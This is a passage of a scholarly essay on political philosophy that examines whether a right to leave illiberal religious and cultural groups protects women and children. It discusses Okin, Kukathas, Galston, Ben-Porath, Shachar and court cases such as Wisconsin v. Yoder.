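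These disadvantages tend to occur together, and they often result from the same practices that give women a reason to leave. A community that takes girls out of school at twelve and marries them at sixteen treats them badly and also makes them less able to leave. Okin's most important point is that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. This is awkward for anyone who treats exit as a protection, because the protection weakens as the treatment gets worse. A sufficiently oppressive group could keep nearly all its women without confining them, and so pass Kukathas's formal test.

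### Why leaving is a poor remedy

Okin would think exit an inadequate remedy even if every woman could use it. A woman who leaves because she has been wronged must give up everything else she values in the group, which may include her parents, friends, language and place of worship, while the people who wronged her lose only her company and her work. When a manager harasses a clerk, we do not think her freedom to resign settles her complaint, even though a job is usually easier to replace than a family.

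A woman may also object to one custom and love the rest. She may want, for example, to keep the Sabbath with her parents and to inherit the same share as her brother. A right of exit only lets her choose between two whole ways of life, neither of which is the one she wants. Kukathas could reply that people in free associations rarely get exactly the terms they want, and that nobody owes them those terms. This is a good reply when the association is a choir that sings only Bach, but it is much weaker when the member wants something the state guarantees to every other citizen, because she would have to give up her family to get it and they would not.

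Okin therefore wanted the state to do more than keep exit open. If a liberal theory of toleration relies on exit, it has to secure a realistic right of exit for women as well as men, which would mean at least decent schooling for girls and protection from early and forced marriage. In her essays of the late 1990s, she also opposed public funding for illiberal education and feared that group rights would strengthen the men who are usually in a position to "determine and articulate the group's beliefs, practices, and interests", a phrase quoted in Philosophie InDebate. She wanted a group's younger women to take part in negotiations for such rights, because the older women might side with the men.

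Okin also suggested, more drastically, that women in a minority culture more patriarchal than the majority around it might be much better off if their culture became extinct and its members joined the majority. She said she would prefer the culture to change so that it supported women's equality, but her critics paid more attention to the suggestion of extinction.

### Fagan's three constraints

The effect of upbringing is the hardest part of Okin's argument to pin down, and Fagan tried in 2006 to describe it more exactly. He distinguishes three ways in which a culture can constrain a member:

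- It can forbid what she wants to do, as Islamic law forbids a Muslim woman to marry a non-Muslim man.
- It can leave the choice open but make her suffer for it, as when parents banish a daughter who refuses the husband they picked.
- It can shape her so thoroughly that to act differently would be to lose her sense of who she is.

Fagan thinks the usual right of exit implicitly offers some redress against prohibitions and penalties, since a woman who leaves escapes the people who impose them. It offers little redress against the constraint of identity, because the woman would have to become someone else to use it. Kukathas would not count this constraint as a loss of freedom, for much the same reason that he calls Fatima free. Fagan sides with the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that consent does not make an arrangement legitimate when people give it because they lack the capacity or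 opportunity to do anything else.

Fagan's main evidence is a study by Sawitri Saharso of abused Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. Dutch law lets them divorce like anyone else, but Saharso found that they generally grow up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage makes a woman a mature adult in the community's eyes. Saharso also says that their religion forbids divorce and remarriage, and that parents often cannot take a daughter back without disgracing the family. Fagan adds the testimony of another Hindu woman, who endured ten years of physical abuse and then killed her husband. She described her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body".

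Much of this evidence concerns penalties more than identity. A woman can foresee and fear her family's disgrace and her community's slander while knowing that her husband treats her badly. The woman who killed her husband called the honour she had to uphold "false", so she had judged that part of her culture and rejected it. Fagan accepts that such testimony shows some women can reflect on their lives and change them. He claims only that culture makes up the whole of identity for some women, not for everyone, and that a theorist may not assume otherwise. This is plausible, and it is enough to cast doubt on a theory that treats the formal right as sufficient for everybody.

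Fagan would keep the right of exit but base it on the conditions people need to use it. He also objects that the right places the whole burden on the victim. If nobody leaves and nobody complains, an observer who looks only at exits will conclude that nothing is wrong, even though some of the women may be in Meliha's position.

### Kukathas's replies

Kukathas answered Okin's earlier papers in a 2000 lecture, published the next year. He agrees with her more than most of her critics do. Kymlicka, Parekh and Martha Nussbaum had suggested that feminism and multiculturalism could be reconciled, but Kukathas thinks that one must give way when they conflict. He would put multiculturalism first, whereas Okin would put feminism first. He also defends her against the charge of cultural imperialism, because many non-Western women criticise their own traditions as she does. Asked whether his theory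 tolerates groups in which the strong dominate the weak and families bully their daughters into marriage, he answers "inescapably yes".

#### Who would control the reformers?

Kukathas disagrees with Okin about the remedy. She would use the state to correct the balance of power inside groups, but he doubts that it would do so. He argues that if powerful men can take control of a small community, they are also better placed than its women to influence the national government. Members of different elites often have more in common with each other than with the people below them. Officials also have interests of their own, above all in staying in power.

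Kukathas gives an example from Australia, where governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. Most of the officials meant well and thought the children would escape stigma and get a better education. Some people also thought the Aboriginal race was dying out and that this might not be a bad thing. The policy caused lasting trauma to the children and their parents, and governments began to abandon it only in the 1970s.

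The Australian example is a serious warning, and it counts directly against Okin's remark about extinction, which is uncomfortably close to what the officials believed. It counts much less against the rest of what she wanted. The officials forced children out of their communities, whereas Okin wanted to keep girls in school and out of forced marriages so that they could decide for themselves as adults. The argument about elites also has limits, because the elders of a sect may answer only to each other, while the government of a liberal state has to face courts, newspapers and an electorate in which half the voters are women.

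Kukathas supports the part of Okin's programme that would give the state no new power, such as refusing groups subsidies. He also writes that culture does not excuse a crime, a breach of contract or a civil wrong. If he means this, a husband in an illiberal group who beats his wife is as guilty as any other husband who does so, and the police should come when she calls. This is hard to reconcile with his admission a year later that the order he wants can include the physical oppression of women. On his 2001 view, he and Okin disagree mainly about whether the state should educate girls against their parents' wishes and how actively it should look for unreported abuse.

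#### The dutiful daughter

Kukathas grants that a woman may accept her position only because others taught her to. But he argues that outsiders who dismiss her preferences as not really her own deny her a voice in a different way. He claims only that a custom has some minimal legitimacy if the members do not reject it, even though putting up with it is not full consent. He thinks outsiders may criticise the custom as much as they like but should be cautious about overriding it.

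He illustrates this with a bride who does not want to marry but obeys her parents out of respect and a deep conviction that it is her duty. A court can fairly easily annul the marriage of a girl who gave in to threats, but it can do little for this bride, and punishing her parents would not change what she believes.

In his later work, Kukathas returned to daughters of this kind by writing about Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman who argued for the education of girls. She is the subject of *The dilemma of a dutiful daughter* (Kukathas, 2009), which appeared in a volume on Okin's philosophy. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with a letter she wrote in 1899, at twenty, in which she says that she could break with the old traditions if it were not for "the love I have for those who gave me life". Kartini read widely and knew what she was missing, so ignorance did not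 keep her at home. She later accepted an arranged marriage and died at twenty-five, soon after the birth of her son.

Both sides can use Kartini's story. Kukathas can say that her parents did not wrong her by being people she loved, and that no state could have freed her from that love or should have tried. Okin could point out that one of Kartini's brothers went to study in the Netherlands. He presumably loved his parents too, but custom did not make him choose between them and an education.

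Kukathas's reply answers part of Okin's argument. If an adult woman knows how others live and still puts her family first, outsiders have no good reason to overrule her, even if they suspect that her upbringing explains her choice. But the reply doesn't cover schooling or early marriage. An eight-year-old girl has no settled view about whether to learn the language of the country she lives in, so teaching her overrides only her parents' preferences.

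#### Does hardship make people able to leave?

The 2012 essay also directly answers Okin's claim about who can leave. According to Martínez Vera's Chilean law thesis, *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (2013), Kukathas argues that the worse a member's situation is, the greater her incentive to leave, and that this incentive gives her the capacity to leave. According to the thesis, he also holds that state intervention should be a last resort, and that the women harmed by a group's customs are responsible for bringing about change from inside the group.

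Martínez Vera objects that this assumes abilities that many women had no chance to develop, and he is right. An incentive can explain why a desperate woman tries to leave, but it doesn't give her a wage or somewhere to sleep. The woman in Fagan's account had a very strong incentive to leave, but after ten years she had still not got away. The advice to work for change from inside also fits badly with a theory in which leaving is the only fundamental right, since women who leave can no longer change the group from inside.

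### Does Okin underrate women's agency?

Other critics complain that Okin treats women in minority cultures as victims who cannot think for themselves. Parekh argues that it is patronising to call women indoctrinated when they do not share the feminist view of their situation, and that doing so denies them the equality that feminists stand for. He concedes that such women are often brainwashed, but he wants outsiders neither to accept everything these women believe about themselves nor to replace it with beliefs of their own.

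Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear the headscarf to school. They wanted to reassure conservative parents that the school would not corrupt them, and to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarf only as a symbol of subordination. He also mentions university-educated white women in Britain who converted to Islam partly because they found its view of women more satisfying.

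These cases show that a woman may have good reasons for a practice that looks to outsiders like submission. But the converts had degrees and had grown up in the wider society, and the schoolgirls were being educated in it. They had much of what Okin thinks a realistic right of exit requires, which is largely why we can accept their decisions as genuine. Martínez Vera describes a harder case from Chile, where a school forbade an eight-year-old Muslim girl to wear the headscarf. Her father made sure she kept wearing it, and she said she agreed with him. Nobody can know how much weight to give an eight-year-old's agreement, and banning the headscarf would not make that clearer.

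In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi K. Bhabha writes that Okin's plan to bring in younger women who have not been co-opted "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". This is a fair point, because someone, probably an official, would have to decide which women had been co-opted. He adds that for many post-colonial peoples liberalism is not so foreign a value, and that it does not belong only to the young. That is a reason to listen to reformers of every age, but it hardly counts against Okin, who claimed such reformers as allies. In 1998 she cited the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing, whose final document told states to protect women's rights whatever their cultural systems. She took this as evidence that thousands of activists from poorer countries were tired of cultural excuses, which in her experience came mostly from powerful men.

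Okin's critics have a stronger case when they say that she pays too little attention to how outsiders treat minority women. The sociologist Saskia Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, accepts that women are at an enormous disadvantage in most of the cultures Okin discusses, but observes that many immigrants in Europe, women as well as men, refuse to become citizens as a protest against racism. A woman may stand by a group that treats her badly because the people outside it treat her badly too. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, goes further and argues that neither exit nor state intervention suits the interests of most minority women. Hostility from outsiders strengthens Okin's case against relying on exit, since it also makes leaving hard, but it weakens her hope that women would be better off if the majority absorbed their culture.

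Parekh also has practical objections. He thinks nobody can measure sexual inequality beyond a certain point, partly because in some societies women have a low position when young and considerable authority as grandmothers. A state that made group rights depend on equality would therefore have no clear test to apply. A community under constant attack is also likely to unite against its critics and delay changes it might otherwise have made. He would insist only on certain basic rights and help reformers inside a community when they ask.

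This is good advice about how to pursue Okin's aims, and it counts against her more sweeping proposals, but it is a weaker answer to her argument about exit. If the basic rights include schooling and freedom from forced marriage, Parekh would give women much of what they need to leave. If they do not, he has to explain how a woman with no schooling and three children can exercise the agency he wants outsiders to respect.

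### Her verdict on the commune member

Okin would say that the woman in the commune very probably lacks a realistic right to leave. Kukathas sees her as free but facing a hard choice. Okin would attribute that difficulty partly to decisions other people made when the woman was a child.

She would also ask why the brother is the one who drives the lorry to market. If the commune keeps that job for men, his better chance of leaving is a result of how it treats women. If women drive the lorry as often as men, Okin would have less reason to object on grounds of sex, though eight years of schooling would still be too little for either of them.

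At 35, the woman could still benefit from evening classes and a cheap flat in the town, and Okin would hardly oppose either. But Okin would not think they fully remedy any injustice in how the commune treats women. The woman would still have to leave her parents, and perhaps her children, to be treated as the women down the road already are. Okin would therefore want the law to protect the woman while she stays, and would refuse the commune public money or special exemptions while it kept its women in an inferior position.

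If the woman said that she was content, Okin would not take this as proof that the commune had treated her fairly. Okin's argument would justify keeping the woman's daughter in school past fourteen, even if both parents objected, but it would not justify forcing the woman to leave.

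## Raz, Galston and others: conditions that make exit usable

Joseph Raz and William Galston take a position between Kukathas and Okin. Like Kukathas, they would tolerate many groups whose rules they think unjust, but only if members have a workable way to leave. Okin complained that both paid too little attention to women, though her own demand for a realistic right of exit has much the same form. It is difficult to define workable exit without prescribing a full liberal education, which these groups would reject.

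### Raz: a vital but imperfect safeguard

Raz tolerates illiberal groups for the same reason he values freedom. Like Kymlicka, he thinks that freedom needs options and that people get them from a culture. In *Multiculturalism*, he compares these options to chess, which has rules a player must follow, such as not moving the rook diagonally. Being a doctor, a parent or a friend also depends on rules, but they are far too complicated to write down, and people learn them by growing up among others who follow them. Someone cut off from her culture therefore loses much of what she could have done with her freedom.

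This gives liberals a reason to support non-liberal cultures as long as they serve their members. Where a culture oppresses some of its members, Raz would support it only so far as the state can neutralise the oppression or make up for it, for example by providing "a convenient exit". By oppression he means a structural feature of a culture that systematically prevents people from expressing an important part of their nature. If the commune member merely hates farm work, he would consider her a misfit rather than oppressed, since every culture fails to suit a few of the people it raises. But if the commune bars all its women from learning a trade, it oppresses them, and Raz would want the state to discourage the rule as well as keep exit open.

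Raz calls the opportunity to leave a vital protection, because groups reform slowly and some members cannot wait. He also calls it a safeguard "however imperfect", and his account of culture explains why. If people learn how to live mostly by habit, an adult cannot learn a new way of life just by reading about it. Raz accepts that adults have only a limited ability to move into another culture, especially if it is very different or others have forced them to move. The commune member would probably settle into another farming commune more easily than into an insurance office.

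A viable opportunity to leave therefore has to begin in childhood. Raz wants the children of every group to learn about the other traditions in their country, and to learn the literacy and mathematics they need for a shared job market. But Dudek (2010), in *There must be some way out of here…?*, counts him among the theorists who would leave schooling to the groups themselves, and suspects that his plan would be very hard to carry out. The worry is fair, because a sect that believes its neighbours are damned is unlikely to teach children what is good about them.

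### Galston's four conditions

The political theorist William Galston is more exact about what leaving takes. His theory rests on *expressive liberty*, which people have when nobody prevents them from living by their deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning, or makes it much harder. In *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston*, a written exchange with him, Bolagnos, Dumitru and colleagues (2006) point out that expressive liberty, unlike autonomy, does not depend on where those beliefs came from. A farmer who inherited his faith and never questioned it has as good a claim to live by it as a convert. A member who has stopped believing has the same claim to live by her new beliefs, but she can seldom do so inside the group. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Galston sets out four conditions for her right to leave to be meaningful.

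A member must know that there are alternatives to the life she leads. The commune member knows about the town, and her brother can tell her what people there buy and wear, but she may not know that women like her rent flats on their own, or that a court might let her see her children if she left. It is unclear how much of this she has to know. A reviewer of *Liberal Pluralism* raises a similar point about people who want to keep others from learning about forms of birth control they reject, and thinks Galston needs more argument to show that this does not amount to a kind of imprisonment.

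She must also be able to assess the alternatives, though nobody has to make her want to. After eight years of school she can presumably read an advertisement and work out whether a cook's wage would cover the rent, so she narrowly meets this condition.

Galston's condition about psychological coercion is the hardest to apply. It rules out brainwashing and other pressure short of physical force. Elders who teach a child that the commune's way of life pleases God are not brainwashing her, since by that standard most religious parents in history would have been brainwashers. It would be different if they read her letters, forbade her to speak to anyone from the town and made her confess every doubt in front of the commune. Many cases fall between these two, and an official who does not share the faith may be too quick to see coercion in them.

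Finally, she must be fit to live outside, meaning able to take part effectively in at least one other way of life. The commune member has cooked for many people for about twenty years, and a hospital kitchen might well hire her. She has little chance of becoming a pharmacist, but this condition does not require that.

So far she is somewhat better off than on Okin's view. But Galston also told his questioners that some practical arrangements "in effect nullify exit rights". He gave the example of fully communal property that reverts to the community when a member leaves, and he thinks the state has a positive duty to prevent this. The commune has this arrangement, as did the Hutterite colony in *Hofer v. Hofer*. Galston's position is surprisingly demanding for a writer known for his tolerance, because Hutterites hold their goods in common as a matter of faith. Jeff Spinner-Halev, whom Ben-Porath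 quotes, has suggested a milder remedy in which the Hutterites would set aside a small fund and give each person who leaves a few thousand dollars.

### Does this bring autonomy back?

Galston's conditions require a good deal of schooling, and two of his questioners thought he was relying on autonomy without acknowledging it. Roberto Merrill asked whether people can really leave unless they are autonomous and, if not, whether the state must educate them for autonomy. Daniel Weinstock thought the conditions would have the state "intervening massively in educational matters", and told Galston that he might be "closer to autonomy liberalism than you let on".

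Galston replied that autonomy, as theorists now use the word, implies a highly developed ability to reflect rationally on oneself and one's community and to criticize both, whereas leaving requires much less. He said his conditions were meant to meet two minimum criteria. The *anti-imprisonment criterion* requires that people who wish to leave be physically, economically and logistically able to. The *anti-brainwashing criterion* forbids education or surroundings that "eradicate any meaningful capacity to choose".

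*The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* defends a modest aim for state schools. Schools should give pupils a reasonable ability to leave their communities if membership becomes too painful, but they need not turn them into people who choose their beliefs rationally.

But if autonomy is the capacity to examine, choose and revise one's way of life, then much of it consists of knowing the alternatives and being able to assess them. Galston refuses only to promote the habit of using that capacity. Few autonomy liberals would force anyone to use it either, so Weinstock seems to be right about the principle. Galston and many autonomy liberals still differ over policy. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County*, Galston sided with the fundamentalist parents, who objected on religious grounds to their children's school textbooks, whereas many autonomy liberals thought the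 children should read them.

The two criteria are also weaker than the four conditions. Meliha, the woman who hates her life but has never heard that women live differently elsewhere, fails the knowledge condition. Yet if she has enough money for the journey, her community would meet both criteria on a literal reading. Nothing prevents her from acting on a wish to leave, although she has never formed one, and she can make judgements, since she condemns the way she lives. Galston would probably answer that isolation as complete as hers is a form of brainwashing, as he says of some closed communities. That is reasonable, but it commits him to having the state ensure that people learn about the outside world, most obviously in schools.

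### Children and *Yoder*

Children are the hardest case for any theory that relies on exit, because the decisions adults make for a girl of ten determine how well she will be able to leave at twenty, and she cannot get those years back if they decide badly.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned a state law that required children to attend school until sixteen. Three Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and a court fined each father five dollars. They argued that high school would teach worldly values at the age when the children should be learning Amish work and preparing for baptism. The Supreme Court ruled that forcing the fathers to send their children would violate their right to the free exercise of religion. The exemption covered the last two years of compulsory schooling.

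Wisconsin argued that a child who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that nothing in the record suggested that employers would not value Amish reliability and hard work. In Galston's terms, he thought children who left would meet the condition of fitness. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, wrote that the case concerned the children's future as well as their parents' religion, and that only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had told the court what she wanted. He added that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with the Amish to do so.

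Burger's answer is good enough for an Amish child who wants to be a carpenter nearby, but it does little for one who wants to be a doctor. Even so, *Yoder* is an easier case than its fame suggests, because a fourteen-year-old who can read, write and do arithmetic in English can return to education later, though with some difficulty. The exemption would be much harder to defend if it began at six. Most young Amish do join the church, but we can't tell from this how much their schooling had to do with it.

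Some liberals would nevertheless give groups authority over the whole of schooling. In "Minors within minorities", the political theorist Rob Reich criticises Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal for this. As Dudek explains, Margalit and Halbertal want the state to support struggling cultures, including illiberal ones, and insist only that nobody force a member to stay. Reich objects that they don't require even minimal conditions for members to be able to use the right to leave, and that the powers they give to groups would probably help illiberal practices survive. He would give the state the final say over what children learn. Dudek agrees, but would let groups add any teaching of their own, partly because a ban would be very hard to enforce. This division is sensible because parents would still have their children's evenings and weekends and most of their affection, which is usually enough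 to pass on a religion.

### Suing over a missing education

Former members of strictly religious communities in Quebec and Israel have sued their governments over the schooling they never received. In Quebec, Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein attended private schools run by the Tash, an insular Hasidic community north of Montreal, in the 1980s and early 1990s. According to CKPG Today's *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate education* (2020), Lowen testified that when he finished school he had never heard of science and could not read or write English or French. The Forward's *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple’s suit over lack of secular education* reported that the couple left the community in 2010 and have struggled financially since.

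In a May 2016 motion, they asked Quebec's Superior Court to declare that the schools were operating illegally, according to TJL, the law firm that acted for them. The CJN's *Former Hasidic students win right to sue schools and Quebec gov’t* adds that they wanted the court to find that the government had broken the same laws by tolerating this. They did not ask for money. The court refused to dismiss the case in 2017 and heard it in February 2020.

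The couple lost that December. Justice Martin Castonguay acknowledged the past problems but, as Global News reported, concluded that they had already been addressed. According to Bucher (2020), he reasoned that laws passed in 2017 allowed the government to act when a child's education was inadequate, and that courts should keep such declarations for "real and current" problems. The couple decided not to appeal.

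The judge may have been right about the law, and the 2017 reform probably does more for children now at school than a declaration would have done. But the government might not use its powers, and the couple said after the judgment that they were still worried about Hasidic children. The case also shows how little a lawsuit can do for the person who brings it. Lowen left school at eighteen and was well into middle age when the court ruled, and winning would have given him only an official statement that someone should have taught him to read French.

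### Ben-Porath's entrance paths

Ben-Porath thinks liberals have focused too much on exit from the group and too little on entry into the wider society. She would keep a narrow right of exit, which protects members from abuse and other violations of their basic rights, and otherwise leave the group alone. In her view, the state should put its effort into what she calls *entrance paths*, policies that make it easier for people who leave to join the wider society.

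She illustrates this with two young members of the polygamous sect in Texas. Teresa is seventeen and has a baby, apparently by a relative twice her age. The state must protect her whatever her religion, and the ordinary laws on sexual consent and marriage already allow it to. Franky stopped believing in his late teens and left. In Ben-Porath's view, nobody had violated his rights, so the state had no reason to interfere with the sect on his account. But he had no training and knew nobody outside, and he fell into substance abuse. He lacked a way into the society outside the sect, and stories like his may also deter other boys from leaving.

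Her proposals mostly copy what countries already do for immigrants. Community colleges could recruit former members. The state could give tax exemptions to associations that leavers form, and clinics could help leavers with housing, banks and doctors. Utah and some other states let some runaway minors become legally independent, so they can take a job or see a doctor without a guardian's signature. After *Yoder*, Wisconsin could have set up a fund for adults who had not finished school, whether Amish or not.

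Ben-Porath would also have the public pay, so she rejects Spinner-Halev's plan for a Hutterite fund. She argues that the colony already loses a member while the wider society gains one, and that the wider society should bear the expense because it values the freedom to move between groups. This is persuasive for a small, poor sect, but less so for the commune, which has had the member's unpaid work since she was fourteen and would now leave taxpayers to pay her first month's rent.

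Leavers need some protection as well as money. Dudek, following Jacob Levy, argues that the wider society has to be safe for them, since former neighbours sometimes threaten, beat or even kill people who leave. Levy would also let leavers found their own communities and keep using the old name, even if the traditional group objects. For example, a woman who has left an Orthodox sect may still want to be an Orthodox Jew.

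Entrance paths would help the commune member a great deal. The state could provide a room, a certificate and a little money without entering the commune.

#### Why Ben-Porath would leave the schools alone

Ben-Porath directs her policies at adults and older teenagers, and opposes using schools to prepare children for exit. She describes Orthodox Jewish girls whose parents want to shield them from the outside world. An education for autonomy would have them learn English and mathematics, question their way of life and perhaps share a classroom with boys. Their community might then regard them as corrupted and unfit to marry. Parents who feared this would move their daughters to private schools or teach them at home, where the state would have even less influence.

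Much of this is a strong objection to mixed classes and to lessons in doubting one's parents, but it doesn't show that a girl should grow up unable to read the language of her country. Ben-Porath herself says that children must be able to take part as civic equals, which she treats as a matter of knowledge, skills and habits. An adult who cannot read a ballot paper or a tenancy agreement can hardly do so. The warning about private schools also carries little weight in a case like Lowen's, because he was already in one, and the complaint was that nobody had made it teach him anything else.

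### Capabilities, and the member who has never heard of the town

Baccarini and Perhat think the state must help everyone develop the capabilities a person needs to live by her conscience. A member needs honest information about the alternatives and her own situation, the ability to evaluate that information, and the ability to live decently in at least one other place. Nobody has to use these capabilities, so a liberal state has no reason to object if Fatima is content to be a wife and mother in her village.

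They defend the demand for information with the example of a judge, Meghan, who condemns a man after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. She has followed her best judgement and feels no unease, but the verdict reflects the purposes of the people who deceived her. Likewise, a woman whose elders hide other ways of life from her may be living by their conscience rather than her own. The comparison works well for elders who know what they are hiding and why, but less well for parents who teach what they sincerely believe, as nearly all parents do.

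A critic could object that cultures disagree about what a decent life is. Baccarini and Perhat answer, following Brian Barry, that people everywhere recognise certain evils, such as physical pain, hunger and the loss of liberty. They mention a complaint that the end of smallpox in India had left the goddess Sittala Devi without a purpose. But her worshippers had sought her protection from the disease, so they evidently also preferred health to sickness. Agreement about such evils is enough to settle that nobody should have to leave a group for a life of hunger or violence, but not how many years of school a decent life requires, which the Amish and the state of Wisconsin disagreed about.

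The capability account does cover Meliha, whom entrance paths do not help. An adult education fund is no use to her because she does not know that there is anywhere to be educated, whereas Franky at least knew about the nearby town. Spinner-Halev thinks few people are as cut off as Meliha, since even very traditional groups cannot keep out the majority's influence, and Dudek agrees that some outside influence always gets in. Lowen's story only partly supports this. He lived close to Montreal and eventually left, but he says he finished school without having heard of science.

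A member may also know that there is a world outside without knowing that it would accept her. She may have seen the town from a lorry and still believe the elders when they say that its people are lonely and cruel and that the police would send her back. To use an entrance path, she has to know that it exists and trust the people who would receive her. The groups with most to fear from this knowledge are unlikely to pass it on, and a poster in the town library won't reach a woman who never goes there.

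Members of the group therefore need some way to learn about entrance paths, and a fairly modest education might be enough. Wherever a child goes to school, she could learn arithmetic and how to read and write the country's language. She could also learn that adults may leave the group and where she can get help if she does. This falls well short of an education for autonomy, and few of Ben-Porath's objections apply to it. It would still require occasional inspections of the commune's school, which some elders would regard as persecution.

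## Green, Shachar and others: protecting members who want to stay

Galston and Ben-Porath would help the commune member get a certificate, a room in the town and some idea of how people live there. She might still want to stay if she believes in the commune's religion, likes working beside her sister, and objects only to the rule that keeps women out of the assembly, which decides how long girls stay at school. As Okin pointed out, a right to leave would let her escape this rule only by giving up everything else in her life there. Any daughter who stayed behind would still live under it.

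Several writers build their theories around members who want to stay. Anne Phillips concludes in *Multiculturalism without Culture* that the right to leave "has to be complemented by the right to stay". A right to stay is harder to define, since a member who stays has to live with others who may like the rules as they are.

### Rights inside the group

Green (1995), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, argued that the reasons for protecting a minority from the majority are also reasons for protecting weaker members from the minority. A sect needs rights because a more powerful body could treat it badly, and the sect's leaders have the same kind of power over its dissenters. Dissenters can be worse off than the group as a whole, because outsiders may despise them for belonging to it while their own leaders punish them for disagreeing. Green warned that liberals who protect only the group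 risk creating a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas later quoted.

Kukathas can answer that people can leave a sect much more easily than a country, so they need fewer rights against the sect. Green took up this comparison in his 1998 article, citing Plato's *Crito*, in which the laws of Athens tell Socrates, who is awaiting execution, that he could have left the city with his property and that by staying he agreed to obey. Few liberals would accept this argument from a modern government, since Canadians' freedom to emigrate does not entitle Canada to jail them without trial.

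Green grants that people may freely take large risks. He asks whether leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members need no rights except exit. This is clearly true of a chess club but doubtful of a commune, since an accountant who moves from Toronto to London would probably lose less than a commune member who moves to a nearby town.

Green also cites *Thomas v. Norris* (1992), in which a court in British Columbia awarded damages to a Coast Salish man whom members of his community had seized and put through a spirit-dancing initiation against his will. His ability to move away would have been a poor defence for their actions.

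The argument shows that members need some rights besides exit, but not that they need all the rights they have against the state. A liberal state may not require its citizens to hold a creed, but a church can hardly do without one. Green reports a helpful suggestion by the legal philosopher Denise Réaume that the standards of most comprehensive groups are somewhat vague, which leaves room for dissent. A woman who says that scripture never barred women from the assembly is arguing about what the commune's own religion requires. Réaume accepts that if the woman cannot persuade the others, she must still be free to leave.

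### What staying proves

People who treat leaving as the proper response to abuse tend to see staying as evidence that no abuse took place. Phillips takes this point from the legal scholar Martha Mahoney, whose main example is the lawyer Anita Hill. During Clarence Thomas's nomination to the US Supreme Court, Hill accused him of sexual harassment, and her critics held it against her that she had continued to work with him.

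Mahoney finds the same reasoning in the way people treat women whose husbands beat them. Many of these women do not see themselves as helpless. They know they can endure a great deal and make hard decisions for their children. Some expect the man to change, and a significant number of men do. They may also play down the violence. Their staying therefore does not prove that they accept the violence or that they cannot act. Phillips uses this point against both Kukathas and Okin. She thinks Kukathas reads too much consent into staying, while Okin comes close to denying that women who stay can make choices.

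Phillips found something similar among young people escaping forced marriages in Britain. The government's Forced Marriage Unit, which dealt with about 350 cases a year when she wrote, helped them find somewhere safe to live. Some drifted back to their families out of loneliness, and a few contacted the unit a second or third time when the pressure to marry resumed. They still wanted the freedom to refuse the marriage, but they wanted their families too.

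### Shachar: dividing authority between group and state

The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar made the case for members like these in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). Phillips reports that Shachar thinks relying on exit forces a member into "a cruel choice of penalties". The member must accept all the group's practices, including those that violate her rights as a citizen, or somehow leave. She has to resolve the conflict by herself, and neither the group nor the state has to change anything.

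Shachar is nevertheless friendlier to groups than Okin is. She writes about *nomoi* groups, her term for groups, mostly religious, that have a comprehensive view of the world and their own law. She thinks women in these groups often value their membership highly, and she would let the groups keep real legal authority. But because members are also citizens, she would divide authority over each area of life between group and state, and let members move between the two.

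Family law, for example, settles questions of membership and status, such as who is married and which children belong to the group, and also distributes property and support. The state might leave membership and status to a religious court but share authority over property and support. If the religious court refused a divorcing wife any part of the house, she could take that dispute to a state court and remain a member in every other respect. Shachar calls this *partial* or *selective* exit, and the wife could return to the group's jurisdiction later.

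The arrangement is also meant to change the group, which is why Shachar calls it *transformative accommodation*. Religious judges who want to keep their authority over property have a reason to offer wives better terms before the wives go elsewhere. Shachar contrasts this with *Yoder*, which in effect divided authority over Amish children's education by age. Since no child could choose between the state and the group, neither authority had a reason to improve.

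Shachar's division can also help people a group won't accept as members. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe, excluded the children of women who married outside it but not the children of men who did. The excluded children lost health care and other benefits. Shachar would let the tribe set its own membership rules but have the state provide the benefits. The children's medical bills would then be covered, but those who wanted to belong to their mother's people would still be excluded.

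Phillips likes the idea but doubts the evidence for it. One of Shachar's examples is a 1984 Malaysian law under which religious courts divide property on divorce, with instructions from the state to lean towards equal shares. The courts then reinterpreted a Malay custom in women's favour. But no wife could threaten to take her case elsewhere, so although the example supports shared authority, it does not show that selective exit puts pressure on a group. Most European states do not share legal authority with religious bodies, and Phillips also thinks they are unlikely to start.

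A more basic difficulty is that a member may want something only the group can give her. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a marriage ends when the husband gives his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce. If he refuses, she cannot remarry within the faith, and any children she has by another man can marry almost no other Jews. A state court can award her half the house but cannot give her a *get*, so selective exit does not provide what she probably cares about most.

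Reitman (2005), in *Multiculturalism and feminism*, also uses religious divorce as the test case in criticising both Okin and Kukathas. Okin would apply the state's general law to minorities, and Kukathas would let a wife leave her group to live under that law. Reitman argues that general law cannot be relied on to remedy the patriarchal practices of minorities, as the case of a wife without a *get* shows. She needs a rule written for her situation, such as the one in Canada's Divorce Act that lets a judge refuse to hear a spouse who is withholding a religious divorce. The rule leaves Jewish law unchanged but gives the husband a reason to use his power under it to grant the divorce.

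### Exit that protects and exit that changes the group

In "On Exit", another essay from 2005, Reitman separates two things people expect from exit: protection for the person who leaves and pressure on the group to treat its members better. Exit protects a woman if she can get out and live decently, but it puts pressure on the group only if the leaders also mind losing her. Shachar's plan depends on that pressure, and Reitman doubts that leaders will always care. She gives the example of Orthodox Jewish leaders, who may prefer a smaller, more committed community to a larger one that has compromised on God's law.

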